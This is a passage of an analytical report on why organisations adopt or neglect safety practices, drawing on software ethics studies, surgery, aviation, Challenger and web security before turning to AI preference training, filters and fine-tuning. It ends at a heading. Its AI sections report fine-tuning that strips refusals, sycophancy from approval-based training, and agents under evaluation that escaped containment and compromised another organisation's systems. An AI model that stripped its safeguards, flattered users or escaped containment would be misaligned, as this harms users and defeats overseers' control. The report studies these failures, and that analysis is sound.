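Other developers felt responsible but didn't control the code. One team's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a security hole. Fixing it wasn't a priority for the other team, so the first team had to look for ways around it. Naming one person to deal with each risk, the usual remedy for diffusion of responsibility, wouldn't have solved this unless that person had authority over both teams. Agents make the problem more common because they often combine tools, data and other agents from several teams. A developer whose product was built this way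 said it was hard to work out who was responsible when something failed.

The same thing happened in software companies before AI agents were common. *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model* (Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues, 2020) draws on the year and a half that two doctoral students spent working inside one company. The students read old code and records, attacked the company's software to find weaknesses, and watched how people reacted. They found that developers sometimes knowingly introduced or ignored security holes because it was hard to manage the responsibilities of everyone with a stake in the product, so training alone wouldn't have prevented those holes.

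Creating an ethics team doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. People interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that some product teams had told them ethical issues were somebody else's problem and tried to hand over all the work, although only the product team understood the model well enough to do it. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and consists of acquaintances, but product managers decide how a product team spends its time.

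Tuladhar and colleagues describe a shared problem that did get fixed. The team had left a private cryptographic key on a server that anyone could reach over the internet. Engineers at first played this down because the company didn't advertise the server. No single person knew both why the key was dangerous and why it was there until the security engineer and the lead engineer talked it through. They worked out that the key was there because of an old way of delivering the product, which the company now used only for internal tests. They then moved it to an internal server with the network engineers' help.

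### Time and "real" work

Even when a risk has a clear owner, work on it competes with other tasks for time. The team in Tuladhar and colleagues' study planned its work in short periods called sprints. It gave each task points for the effort it would take and could fit 60 to 70 points into a sprint. Security tasks tended to get a lot of points because engineers had to research the solution and find out who relied on the feature they were changing. One security task could therefore push several new features out of the plan. After the team had put a few security tasks into one sprint, the lead engineer suggested also adding some "real tickets."

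Over the eight months, the team recorded 15 security problems besides those on the official checklists. It approved eight for repair and put six into a sprint, but dropped two of these when customers made urgent requests. The team built security products, had been told by management to take security seriously, and had become enthusiastic about it, so the unfixed problems are weak evidence of indifference. Some were also hard to fix. Around 20 customer sites still used an old version of one system, and customers didn't want to give up a feature that let attackers run their own commands.

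An earlier poster from the project Palombo worked on (2019) records two reasons people in a company gave for leaving flaws alone. The reasons were that fixing everything would cost too much and distract from innovation, and that attackers were unlikely to find bugs that had been there for years. The second reason is convenient for a busy team because it makes a flaw seem safer the longer nobody fixes it.

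AI companies and their customers add their own production pressure. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams welcomed their suggestions until the suggestions threatened a launch date. Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users. One intern had to look for evidence that a social platform would lose more money by ignoring harm than by slowing its users down, but never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations disrupted the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months. An engineer interviewed by Bappy and colleagues complained that executives were pushing AI coding tools without understanding the security problems these tools cause.

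Teams found time when somebody outside asked for the work, or when the risk was already in the news. One IBM developer prioritized keeping personal data away from outside tools because clients always worried about it. In an older study, an engineer found a fault in software that simulated construction cranes. Several well-known crane accidents had happened recently, and the company investigated at once. Rakova and colleagues had also heard that companies tended to act only under outside pressure. Eleven IBM developers mentioned regulation, which suggests that this pressure still works, at least for the risks that laws and clients cover.

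### Who can stop a release

The crane engineer took part in *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), a study based on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews with software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work. The study shows what happened after engineers raised their concerns, but it can't show how common such concerns are because the researchers advertised for people who had them.

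Practitioners found it easiest to get fixes when their concern was about a bug, because the company also wanted the product to work, and harder when it was about a feature someone had requested. One engineer's boss wanted an app to track workers at all times. The engineer suggested turning the tracking off whenever a worker left the site, and the boss agreed about the privacy problem but refused the fix as too much work. Another engineer worried that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny people insurance, and proposed a "maybe" answer for houses near a boundary. The client didn't care, and the engineer's manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the job as ordered.

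Engineers who objected to their company's entire business had almost no options. One, at a payday lender, pointed out that taking the concern seriously would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

Ethics staff at large companies also lacked authority. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Product teams also tended to consult the ethics staff late, after training the model, when a serious objection would mean delay. Rakova and colleagues recommended giving people at several levels of a company veto power. By the time of Ali's interviews, a few participants worked at companies that required an assessment of every product's possible effects at the start of development and a committee's approval for sensitive products. They mostly liked this process and said it caught problems that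 would otherwise have been missed. Neither study measured whether those products did less harm.

A veto is also weak if the people it restrains can remove it. At Tuladhar's company, management had the team install a scanner that checked the software for outdated components with known flaws. The scanner found so many problems that engineers couldn't add new code, so the team understandably switched it off by default and opened a task to deal with the flaws later. Someone who knew only that the company had installed a scanner would have thought the company was better protected than it was.

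Sometimes one person's refusal was enough to make management reconsider. An engineer on hospital software thought a rushed update could endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he wouldn't do it. Management then questioned whether the update was necessary. The engineer in the insurance case was also willing to lose his job, and did leave, so determination doesn't explain why the results differed. The danger to patients was perhaps harder to dismiss, and in the insurance case the client had already made the decision.

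Resigning had equally mixed results. One contractor turned down a project and watched the company hire someone else, as the replaceability argument predicts. Another quit and later heard that the client had cancelled the whole project. These stories come from the people who left, who may overestimate their importance or know little of what happened next.

### What objecting costs

Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part wouldn't let the researchers record them. People in the worst positions may have been the least free to speak, in which case the interviews understate the risk. On the other hand, unhappy employees may have been more eager to talk than contented ones.

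Participants described a career risk that came mostly from routine promotion decisions. Companies promoted people for launching products and improving metrics, so an employee who spent a month on fairness had less to show at the next review. Raising concerns carried further risks. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, without the seniority to make that decision or any protection afterwards. Participants said the pressure was worse for women and members of minorities, and several mentioned the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

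How much people can risk by objecting also depends on their lives outside work. Some engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues mentioned children, debts or medical conditions. Immigrants whose visas depend on their job may have to leave the country if they can't quickly find another. One engineer could afford to act because of money from his late father's life insurance, and another because his parents had promised to help. If this is typical, the people who object will often be those with savings rather than those with the strongest concerns. A friendly boss could also make it harder to speak up. One engineer found it easier to object when working remotely because he cared less about what his manager thought.

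A newer survey suggests that silence is common well beyond people who volunteer to discuss ethics. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social effects of a project at their current employer, and most said they would ignore the problem if work put them in a compromising position. The survey covers software in general, and people may behave better or worse than they predict, but their regret was about projects they had worked on.

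A few practices made it easier to object. One company had a rule that nobody had to work on military software, so an engineer there could decline without accusing anyone. Senior staff at companies with many projects could ask to switch, though the original project usually went on without them. An ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product.

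A machine learning researcher in the study by Widder and colleagues did something similar when his project was going to identify people from pictures of their faces. He told management that he feared bias and surveillance, but he also argued that the team was too short-staffed for identification and should build something easier, a system that checks whether two pictures show the same person. Management agreed. He changed what the team built because of a concern about AI, but someone reading the project's records might see only a staffing decision.

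## How safety practices spread in medicine, aviation and software security

AI companies are too young to show which safety practices last. Surgeons, pilots and programmers have been adopting or ignoring precautions for much longer, and some of their records are good enough to show what influenced those choices.

### Why precautions spread slowly

The sociologist Everett Rogers studied diffusion, the spread of a practice among possible adopters. Typically a few people adopt it first, many follow within a short time, and the rest adopt it gradually. Rogers identified five attributes of a practice that predict how fast it spreads. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* (Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, 2023) defines them. Relative advantage is how much better the practice seems than the old way, whether in money, convenience or prestige. Compatibility is how well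 it fits people's values, experience and needs. Complexity, which slows adoption, is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability is how easily people can test it on a small scale, and observability is how easily others can see the results.

According to *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, these attributes explain 49% to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. Those figures are probably too high, because much of the research asked people about innovations that had already spread, and a practice may look better once it is popular.

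A preventive innovation is one that people adopt now to avoid a harm that may never come. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) argues that such innovations spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives the examples of a low-salt diet, a burglar alarm and flood insurance. All three require money or effort right away, and their relative advantage is uncertain because the heart attack, burglary or flood might never have happened. A trial does little to reduce this uncertainty, since a month without a burglary is weak evidence that the alarm works.

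Even a year's results may not show that an AI safeguard works. Suppose a filter halves a company's yearly chance of a serious incident, from 2% to 1%. About 99 of 100 companies with the filter will have no serious incident that year, compared with about 98 of 100 companies without it, so an engineer who asked around would see almost no difference.

A preventive benefit doesn't always put people off. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen expected it to make Finns less interested in renting solar panels or buying solar electricity, but among 284 survey respondents, belief that solar would prevent environmental harm was the strongest predictor of wanting to sign up. The respondents had chosen to take the survey on an electricity company's website, and nobody checked whether they signed up. The gap between intention and behaviour described earlier could easily explain why this result differs from Rogers's.

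### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

The popular story that anaesthesia spread much faster than antisepsis, told by the surgeon Atul Gawande in *Slow Ideas* (2013), fits the theory well. In October 1846 a dentist in Boston used ether to prevent a patient from feeling pain during an operation. By February 1847 surgeons were using anaesthesia in almost all the capitals of Europe, and within seven years virtually every hospital in America and Britain had adopted it. Joseph Lister published his antiseptic method, which used carbolic acid to kill germs in wounds, in 1867. Infection was then killing as many as half of patients after major operations, yet the method took a generation to become routine.

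Gawande argues that anesthesia spread faster than antisepsis because pain was obvious to everyone in the room and an unconscious patient made the surgeon's job easier. Germs were invisible, infections appeared days later, and the carbolic acid used as an antiseptic burned surgeons' hands. He doubts that money or complexity explains the difference, since a lower death rate should also have attracted paying patients, and anesthesia was complicated too, with early ether inhalers needing constant adjustment.

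Historical records support the first half of this story, with exceptions. In April 1852, *Philadelphia County Medical Society* reported a debate in which a Dr Patterson complained that the city's main hospital had never allowed anaesthetics. He had distrusted them himself until he watched doctors use chloroform in Edinburgh. A colleague replied that one acknowledged death in 9,000 operations at a London hospital outweighed the relief of pain in all the others. Doctors who accepted anaesthesia also withheld it from many patients. Coulehan (1998), summarising Martin Pernick's book *A Calculus of Suffering*, describes surgeons who thought that men, the poor, and Black and Native American people felt less pain. Still, *Honour and subsistence* notes that Pernick and Stephanie Snow, two historians who question the celebratory version, accept that ether had an immediate and powerful effect on American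 surgery.

Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, argues that Lister's critics had very good reasons to doubt his antiseptic method, given what surgeons knew at the time. One leading surgeon in Leeds said his colleagues had tried the method and abandoned it because it didn't work. Another Leeds surgeon assured Lister that they were as confident in it as ever, and blamed any failures on people not following the rules. Blaming every failure on the user makes it hard for any result to count against the method.

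According to Brown (2022), in *The 'New World of Surgery'*, Lister and his followers also kept changing both their practice and their theory over 15 years, and the dispute continued until at least the mid-1880s. Brown suspects that one surgeon's memory of the famous blood-encrusted coats, which Gawande mentions as a sign of surgeons' backwardness, was shaped by a later campaign to keep germs out of the operating room altogether. Lister and many of his followers at first viewed that campaign with ambivalence or hostility.

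Antisepsis spread more slowly than anaesthesia, partly because surgeons had reasonable doubts about a method that was still changing and had produced mixed results. Some AI engineers who decline a new safeguard may, like the Leeds surgeons, be worried about the risk but unconvinced by the remedy.

### The surgical checklist

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams paused at set points to confirm things like the patient's identity and whether they had given antibiotics. The Hospitalist's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths* reports that the study covered more than 7,600 patients. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

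Hospitals around the world then adopted checklists, and Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to use them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
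| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations or patients | about 3,700 | about 3,950 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The small changes in Ontario could be due to chance. The data are consistent with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, so the checklist may have saved some lives, but they are not consistent with the near halving seen in the eight hospitals.

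One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. MDedge's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* calls the hospitals' self-reported "100%" compliance unlikely. Researchers observed this problem directly at an American children's hospital whose records also showed full compliance. In the 142 operations they watched, no team completed all 13 items the researchers looked for, and the average was about four.

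The eight-hospital study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from other improvements over the same months, and staff may take more care when they know researchers are measuring complications. Ontario's hospitals started from a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement, and three months may be too short for habits to change.

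Lucian Leape, an expert on patient safety, thought the checklist's benefit came from teamwork. He told Newsday that a team becomes more of a team by adapting the list to its own needs, and that leaders have to drive this change. A hospital that is given a finished list and told to use it would miss most of that benefit. In a later trial at two Norwegian hospitals, surgical departments started using the list in a random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. This drop is hard to attribute to weak study design, and it supports the view that checklists can work. Poor use of the list therefore probably explains at least some of the disappointing result in Ontario.

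Audit and feedback, which means measuring professionals' work and showing them the results, is another way to change what they do. The 2025 Cochrane review, led by Noah Ivers, gathered 292 studies, mostly of doctors, and found a median improvement of 2.7 percentage points. If half of patients were getting the recommended treatment before, about 53% would get it afterwards. The middle half of the results ranged from no improvement to 8.6 points, and an average weighted towards larger studies was 6.2 points. These are useful gains for a cheap method. They are far smaller than the gains when researchers asked developers to store passwords securely, but the doctors, unlike the developers, had usually already been asked to follow the recommended practice.

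More intensive help can change practice and still not reduce harm. *Slow Ideas* describes the start of a trial in India in which coaches visited birth attendants and helped them follow a childbirth checklist. In the results, published in 2017, attendants with two months of coaching performed 73% of the essential practices that observers checked, compared with 42% in the control group. Four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. But the rate of death or serious complications was almost the same in the two groups, at 15.1% and 15.3%. The hospitals lacked staff, equipment and emergency surgery, which the birth attendants could not provide themselves.

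### How airline crews learned to speak up

In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while working on a landing-gear problem. The other two crew members mentioned that fuel was running low but didn't press the point hard enough. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended training captains to listen and junior crew to be assertive. Participants at a 1979 NASA workshop named this approach, which is now called crew resource management (CRM).

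United Airlines started a full training programme in crew resource management (CRM) in 1981, and other airlines followed. Some pilots dismissed the early courses as charm school. Later versions had crews practise together in simulators, where they could see how a missed warning led to a crash. A 2001 review of 58 studies by the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that crews generally liked the training and that it often improved their attitudes and behaviour. Crashes are too rare for the reviewers to tell whether the training prevented them. The best-known success is a 1989 United flight that lost all normal steering when an engine failed. The crew, helped by an instructor who happened to be on board, steered with the remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people survived. The captain gave much of the credit to CRM.

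United Airlines began training its pilots in crew resource management (CRM) 17 years before the US aviation regulator required major airlines to do so. The regulator published guidance in 1989 but did not make the training mandatory until March 1998. After that, a careful airline no longer paid for training that its rivals could skip.

Incident reporting can give aviation trainers and regulators examples of errors before anyone dies from them. In 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's never heard about it. Since 1976, crews have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually escapes a penalty.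 The reports can't show how common an error is, because people choose whether to send them. Aircraft, simulators and warning systems also improved over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of aviation's safety record is due to crew resource management (CRM).

### Changed defaults in software security

Software companies have sometimes improved security without persuading many people to care about it. Web encryption is the clearest case. In late 2015 browsers loaded about 40% of pages over an encrypted connection. A website needed a certificate to encrypt its pages, and most certificates cost money and had to be renewed by hand. That December a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt started issuing free certificates that software can obtain and renew automatically. By June 2017 the share of pages loaded over an encrypted connection was 58%. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser, which already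 labelled some unencrypted pages "Not secure", extended the label to all of them. By February 2020 the share had reached 81%.

The two changes don't fully explain the rise in encryption. Google's search engine had ranked encrypted sites slightly higher since 2014, and some hosting companies turned on encryption for all their customers. But much of the rise came before Chrome labelled ordinary unencrypted pages, which suggests that cutting the cost and effort of encryption made a difference by itself.

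Changing a default worked less well for MongoDB, a popular database. In early 2017 attackers wiped tens of thousands of MongoDB databases, many of which their owners had left open to the internet without a password, and demanded ransoms. From version 3.6, released later that year, a new installation accepted connections only from the computer it ran on unless someone changed the setting. Yet in 2020 an attacker left ransom notes on about 22,900 databases without passwords, nearly half of the MongoDB databases reachable online. The new default didn't close old databases, and developers who opened new ones to other computers could still forget to set a password.

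Package registries, which distribute code that other programmers build on, went further and made two-factor login compulsory. Someone who steals a popular maintainer's password can slip malicious code into thousands of products. In May 2022 GitHub, which owns the JavaScript registry npm, reported that only 6.4% of npm's users had turned on two-factor login. That year npm began requiring it for maintainers of the most important packages, and from 2024 the Python registry PyPI required it of everyone. On GitHub's own site, about 95% of the contributors who received a similar requirement in 2023 complied. But in 2025 a maintainer with two-factor login fell for a fake security email, and the attacker added malicious code to packages with billions of weekly downloads.

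Android's programmers got stricter tools to prevent memory errors, in which a program reads or overwrites the wrong part of a computer's memory. Attackers can exploit these errors, which the older languages C and C++ allow. Google began writing more new Android code in languages that prevent most of them, such as Rust. It mostly left the old code alone, which worked because most memory errors are in new code, and programmers find and fix many of them as the code ages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's reported vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022 and below 20% in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall just because other kinds of vulnerability became more common.

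| Change | Who bore most of the cost | Did individual developers have to care? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free certificates and browser warnings | Let's Encrypt's sponsors, hosting companies and site owners | Often not, if the host handled it |
| Private database by default | The vendor, and developers who needed remote access | Not for a new database on one computer, but otherwise yes |
| Compulsory two-factor login | Maintainers, many of them unpaid | No, but they had to comply |
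| Rust in Android | Google, through training and new tools | Those who chose the language did; programmers who used it got the checks automatically |

People can resent the extra work a safeguard requires of them. One volunteer deleted and re-uploaded his Python package in protest after PyPI classed it as critical, saying the rule served companies and took up his free time. Rust had an advantage because it also saved effort. Google reported in 2025 that its programmers had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them. Some of that difference may reflect which projects used Rust, but a safeguard that also speeds up current work is not purely preventive in Rogers's sense.

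All four cases depended on a small number of concerned people at organisations that controlled a tool used by millions, as AI vendors now do.

### How a warning becomes normal

Safety practices can also weaken while everyone follows procedure. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply to AI the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of normalisation of deviance, which she developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It means that people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because it has repeatedly not led to disaster.

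Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After early flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded some of them, which wasn't supposed to happen. They recorded the damage openly and studied it, but the shuttle had come back each time, so NASA gradually came to treat erosion as an acceptable risk. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because the cold could make the seals fail. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

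The evidence linking cold to seal damage was stronger than it looked that night, because the engineers' charts left out the flights without damage. All four of the coldest earlier launches had damaged seals, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. Barkett and colleagues emphasise that schedule pressure had also reversed the burden of proof. Managers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but now engineers who wanted to stop it had to show that it was unsafe.

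All 24 space shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s final launch had returned safely, but this record was less reassuring than it seemed. If every launch had a one-in-25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38% of the time. If the chance were one in ten, it would happen about 8% of the time.

Vaughan argues that managers sincerely believed the Challenger launch was safe, because over years of earlier decisions they had come to see O-ring damage as normal. This differs from the theory that they knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. If Vaughan is right, harsher punishment wouldn't do much to prevent such decisions, though it might deter managers who knew they were risking lives. The Thiokol engineers were worried about this specific component and raised the matter through the proper channel, but they still couldn't stop the launch.

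### Accident research applied to AI

Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and argue that all four now operate at frontier AI companies. The first is production pressure. The second is false assurance from past success, as when a model's uneventful release makes it easier to approve a stronger one. The third is structural secrecy, in which dividing work among teams keeps warnings from decision-makers. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators handled small faults informally, so nobody with the authority to act saw how many there were. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the regulator was supposed to supervise, and AI companies mostly write, run and enforce their own safety policies.

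Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw similar lessons from a wider range of failures. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) In one example, developers of a system that allocated extra medical care were explicitly worried about racial bias but didn't notice that their measure of illness would cause it. They used patients' past medical costs, and because less was spent on Black patients in the US for the same illness, the system underestimated their needs.

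Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of safety paperwork. Documents help when a team uses them to make decisions, but they can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase taken from an earlier critic of auditing. This happened with the data scientists described earlier, who filled in assessment templates after finishing the work. Appointing an official critic has the same weakness. In group experiments, an assigned devil's advocate has little effect if the others know the disagreement is only a role.

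Kroll and colleagues' most useful positive example comes from the technology industry itself. Engineers who keep large websites running often use an "error budget". A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that allowance, the team stops launching features until the service is reliable again. Leaders can override the rule, but because they agreed to it in advance, an engineer who wants a delay doesn't have to argue for it from scratch each time. Kroll and colleagues point out that this works partly because downtime hurts the company. They expect regulation or other outside pressure to be necessary when the harm falls on other people.

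The two papers differ on which risks deserve attention, but an organisation that ignores bad news is dangerous on either view. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of catastrophe from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from deployed systems, while Barkett and colleagues think a large AI failure might be impossible to recover from.

Neither paper shows how often these mechanisms lead to disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which means they all ended badly. Many organisations with tight schedules and divided teams never have a disaster, and researchers would need to compare them with those that do to estimate the danger. Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive evidence for AI, and that changes to companies' safety policies could reflect learning as well as drift. They suggest checking whether the changes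 follow new safety evidence or rivals' releases. This is sensible, but rivals release models so often that almost any change will come soon after a release.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Surgeons can count deaths and Google can count memory errors, but AI developers have few agreed measures of failure. Barkett and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning or normal. Without a measure, a company can't tell whether a safeguard worked or whether its staff only completed a checklist. Some incidents are clearly warnings. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that in July 2026 agents under evaluation escaped their containment and compromised another organisation's systems. AI companies could share such near misses, as airlines do, before anyone agrees on an overall measure of safety.

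AI also changes faster. US airlines had 17 years between the first full CRM course and the rule that made such training compulsory, whereas a filter designed for one model may be obsolete within a year. Practices that concern how people work together should last longer. CRM survived several generations of aircraft because captains still needed to listen to their crews, and a rule about who can stop a release doesn't depend on the model.

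Competition is probably the most serious difference. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, while a surgeon who pauses for a checklist doesn't lose business to a faster surgeon. Aviation faces this pressure too, despite being one of the most closely regulated industries in the world. When Airbus announced a more efficient plane, Boeing responded by modifying the old 737 because a new design would have taken longer. Airlines adopted CRM while competing with each other, but the training was cheap compared with delaying an aircraft.

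AI safeguards that are cheap, or that save developers work as Rust did, could spread much as the security practices did. A few vendors supply the models behind many products, so they can deliver such a safeguard to millions of users faster than any health ministry could change practice in 101 hospitals. The analogy is weakest for a safeguard that causes months of delay, has no agreed test of success and mainly protects outsiders, because CRM, encryption and Rust did not face all three obstacles at once.

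## Which safeguards and alignment techniques AI developers adopt

Almost all AI companies train their models on people's judgements about which of a model's answers are better. This is an alignment technique, meaning a method for making a model behave as its developers intend, and it made the companies' models much easier to sell. Release documents, product settings and usage logs show that other safeguards have spread less evenly, and many of those that mainly benefit outsiders have spread least.

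### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. At that stage it is fluent but unhelpful. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online.

The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write good answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of the model's own answers and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, which is 73% for a one-point gap and 88% for a two-point gap. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without the penalty, training tends to produce strange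 answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for safety reasons. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of video clips. People can easily recognise a backflip but would struggle to define one in a formula, and the researchers expected the same to be true of many goals people want AI to pursue.

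The commercial case became clear in 2022, when OpenAI published results for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, its answers included made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more when told to be toxic, and it was no less biased on OpenAI's tests. Even a company with no interest in safety would have had reason to want the new model, and OpenAI had already made it the default for customers.

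An alignment technique's "alignment tax" is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to use it. The tax was low for InstructGPT, whose final stage of training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The model got worse at some standard tests, such as translating French, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. Anthropic found the same year that preference training made small models worse at standard tests but left large ones as good or better. OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of exam questions before this training and 74.0% after it, though its estimates of how likely its answers were to be right became less accurate.

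Free software then made preference training cheap for everyone else. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, raising the chance of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO keeps two large networks in memory at once, compared with about four for standard RLHF. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, added DPO to a free software library, and its staff used it that year to train the model Zephyr in two to four hours on 16 graphics chips. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, a four-hour run would cost $128. Zephyr beat a Meta model ten times its size on a popular test of chat ability.

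Zephyr's developers also removed examples of cautious behaviour from its training data, after finding that this made the model more helpful and improved its score on that test. They warned users that it would probably produce problematic text if asked. They had used preference training, an alignment technique, to make a more useful but less cautious model. The number of companies that use preference training is therefore a poor measure of how many are trying to prevent harm.

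There seems to be no complete count of developers that use preference training, but technical reports for Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 all describe some form of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) an effective way to teach models beneficial behaviour, but warns that too much training for human approval can make them deceptive or sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Preference training has become popular because what customers like is often, though not always, good for them.

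### What downstream developers inherit

Developers who build on an existing model get its preference training without having to choose it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so developers who chose the same model would start with the same trained-in refusals, whether or not they worried about AI risk.

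A model can lose those refusals if the developer trains it further, which is known as fine-tuning. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with most harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. When the researchers used an ordinary set of instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from about 6% to about 32%. These figures come from old models, and vendors can screen customers' fine-tuning data. But Bengio and colleagues list simple modifications to a model among the ways to get round its safeguards. A developer who fine-tunes a model to answer insurance questions should therefore repeat the safety tests, but may not know to do so.

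AI companies also can't train a model for everything that other developers will connect it to. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a service that lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot doesn't know every setting in which its customers will use their agents, and the customers can't inspect the OpenAI models that the agents run on. Breeze requires human approval of actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically, such as when a database changes, and act without approval.

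### Filters that are on by default, and filters that aren't

Many developers also use a separate filter, usually a smaller model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues consider filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

Anthropic has published unusually specific figures on the drawbacks of filters. In early 2025 it tested filters trained to catch requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. They cut the success rate of a set of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, which would mean 38,000 more refusals a day for a service with ten million daily requests. Anthropic later reported a version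 that needed only about 1% more computation, so this drawback, like that of preference training, shrank once engineers worked on it.

Whether developers use broader filters often depends on the platform. Microsoft's Azure service filters violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content by default for OpenAI's models, and developers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off completely. Google's earlier Gemini models also blocked such content by default, but for Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, Google's documentation listed the adjustable filters as off unless developers turned them on. Some protections, such as those for child safety, stayed on. Google may have thought the newer models were good enough at refusing on their own, but developers who never changed the settings got less filtering than with the earlier models.

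Platforms for building agents also tend to let customers decide whether to use safeguards. According to Staufer and colleagues, services such as Zapier and Salesforce generally offer safeguards as optional modules and say little about built-in protection. Nine of the 30 agents had no documented safeguards against harmful actions. In the password experiments, no student turned on optional protection without being asked for security, which suggests that optional safeguards tend to go unused.

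A filter can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest safety report, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filtering for chemical and biological risks. During that time, an outside observer would have counted the filter as adopted.

### Permission requests in coding agents

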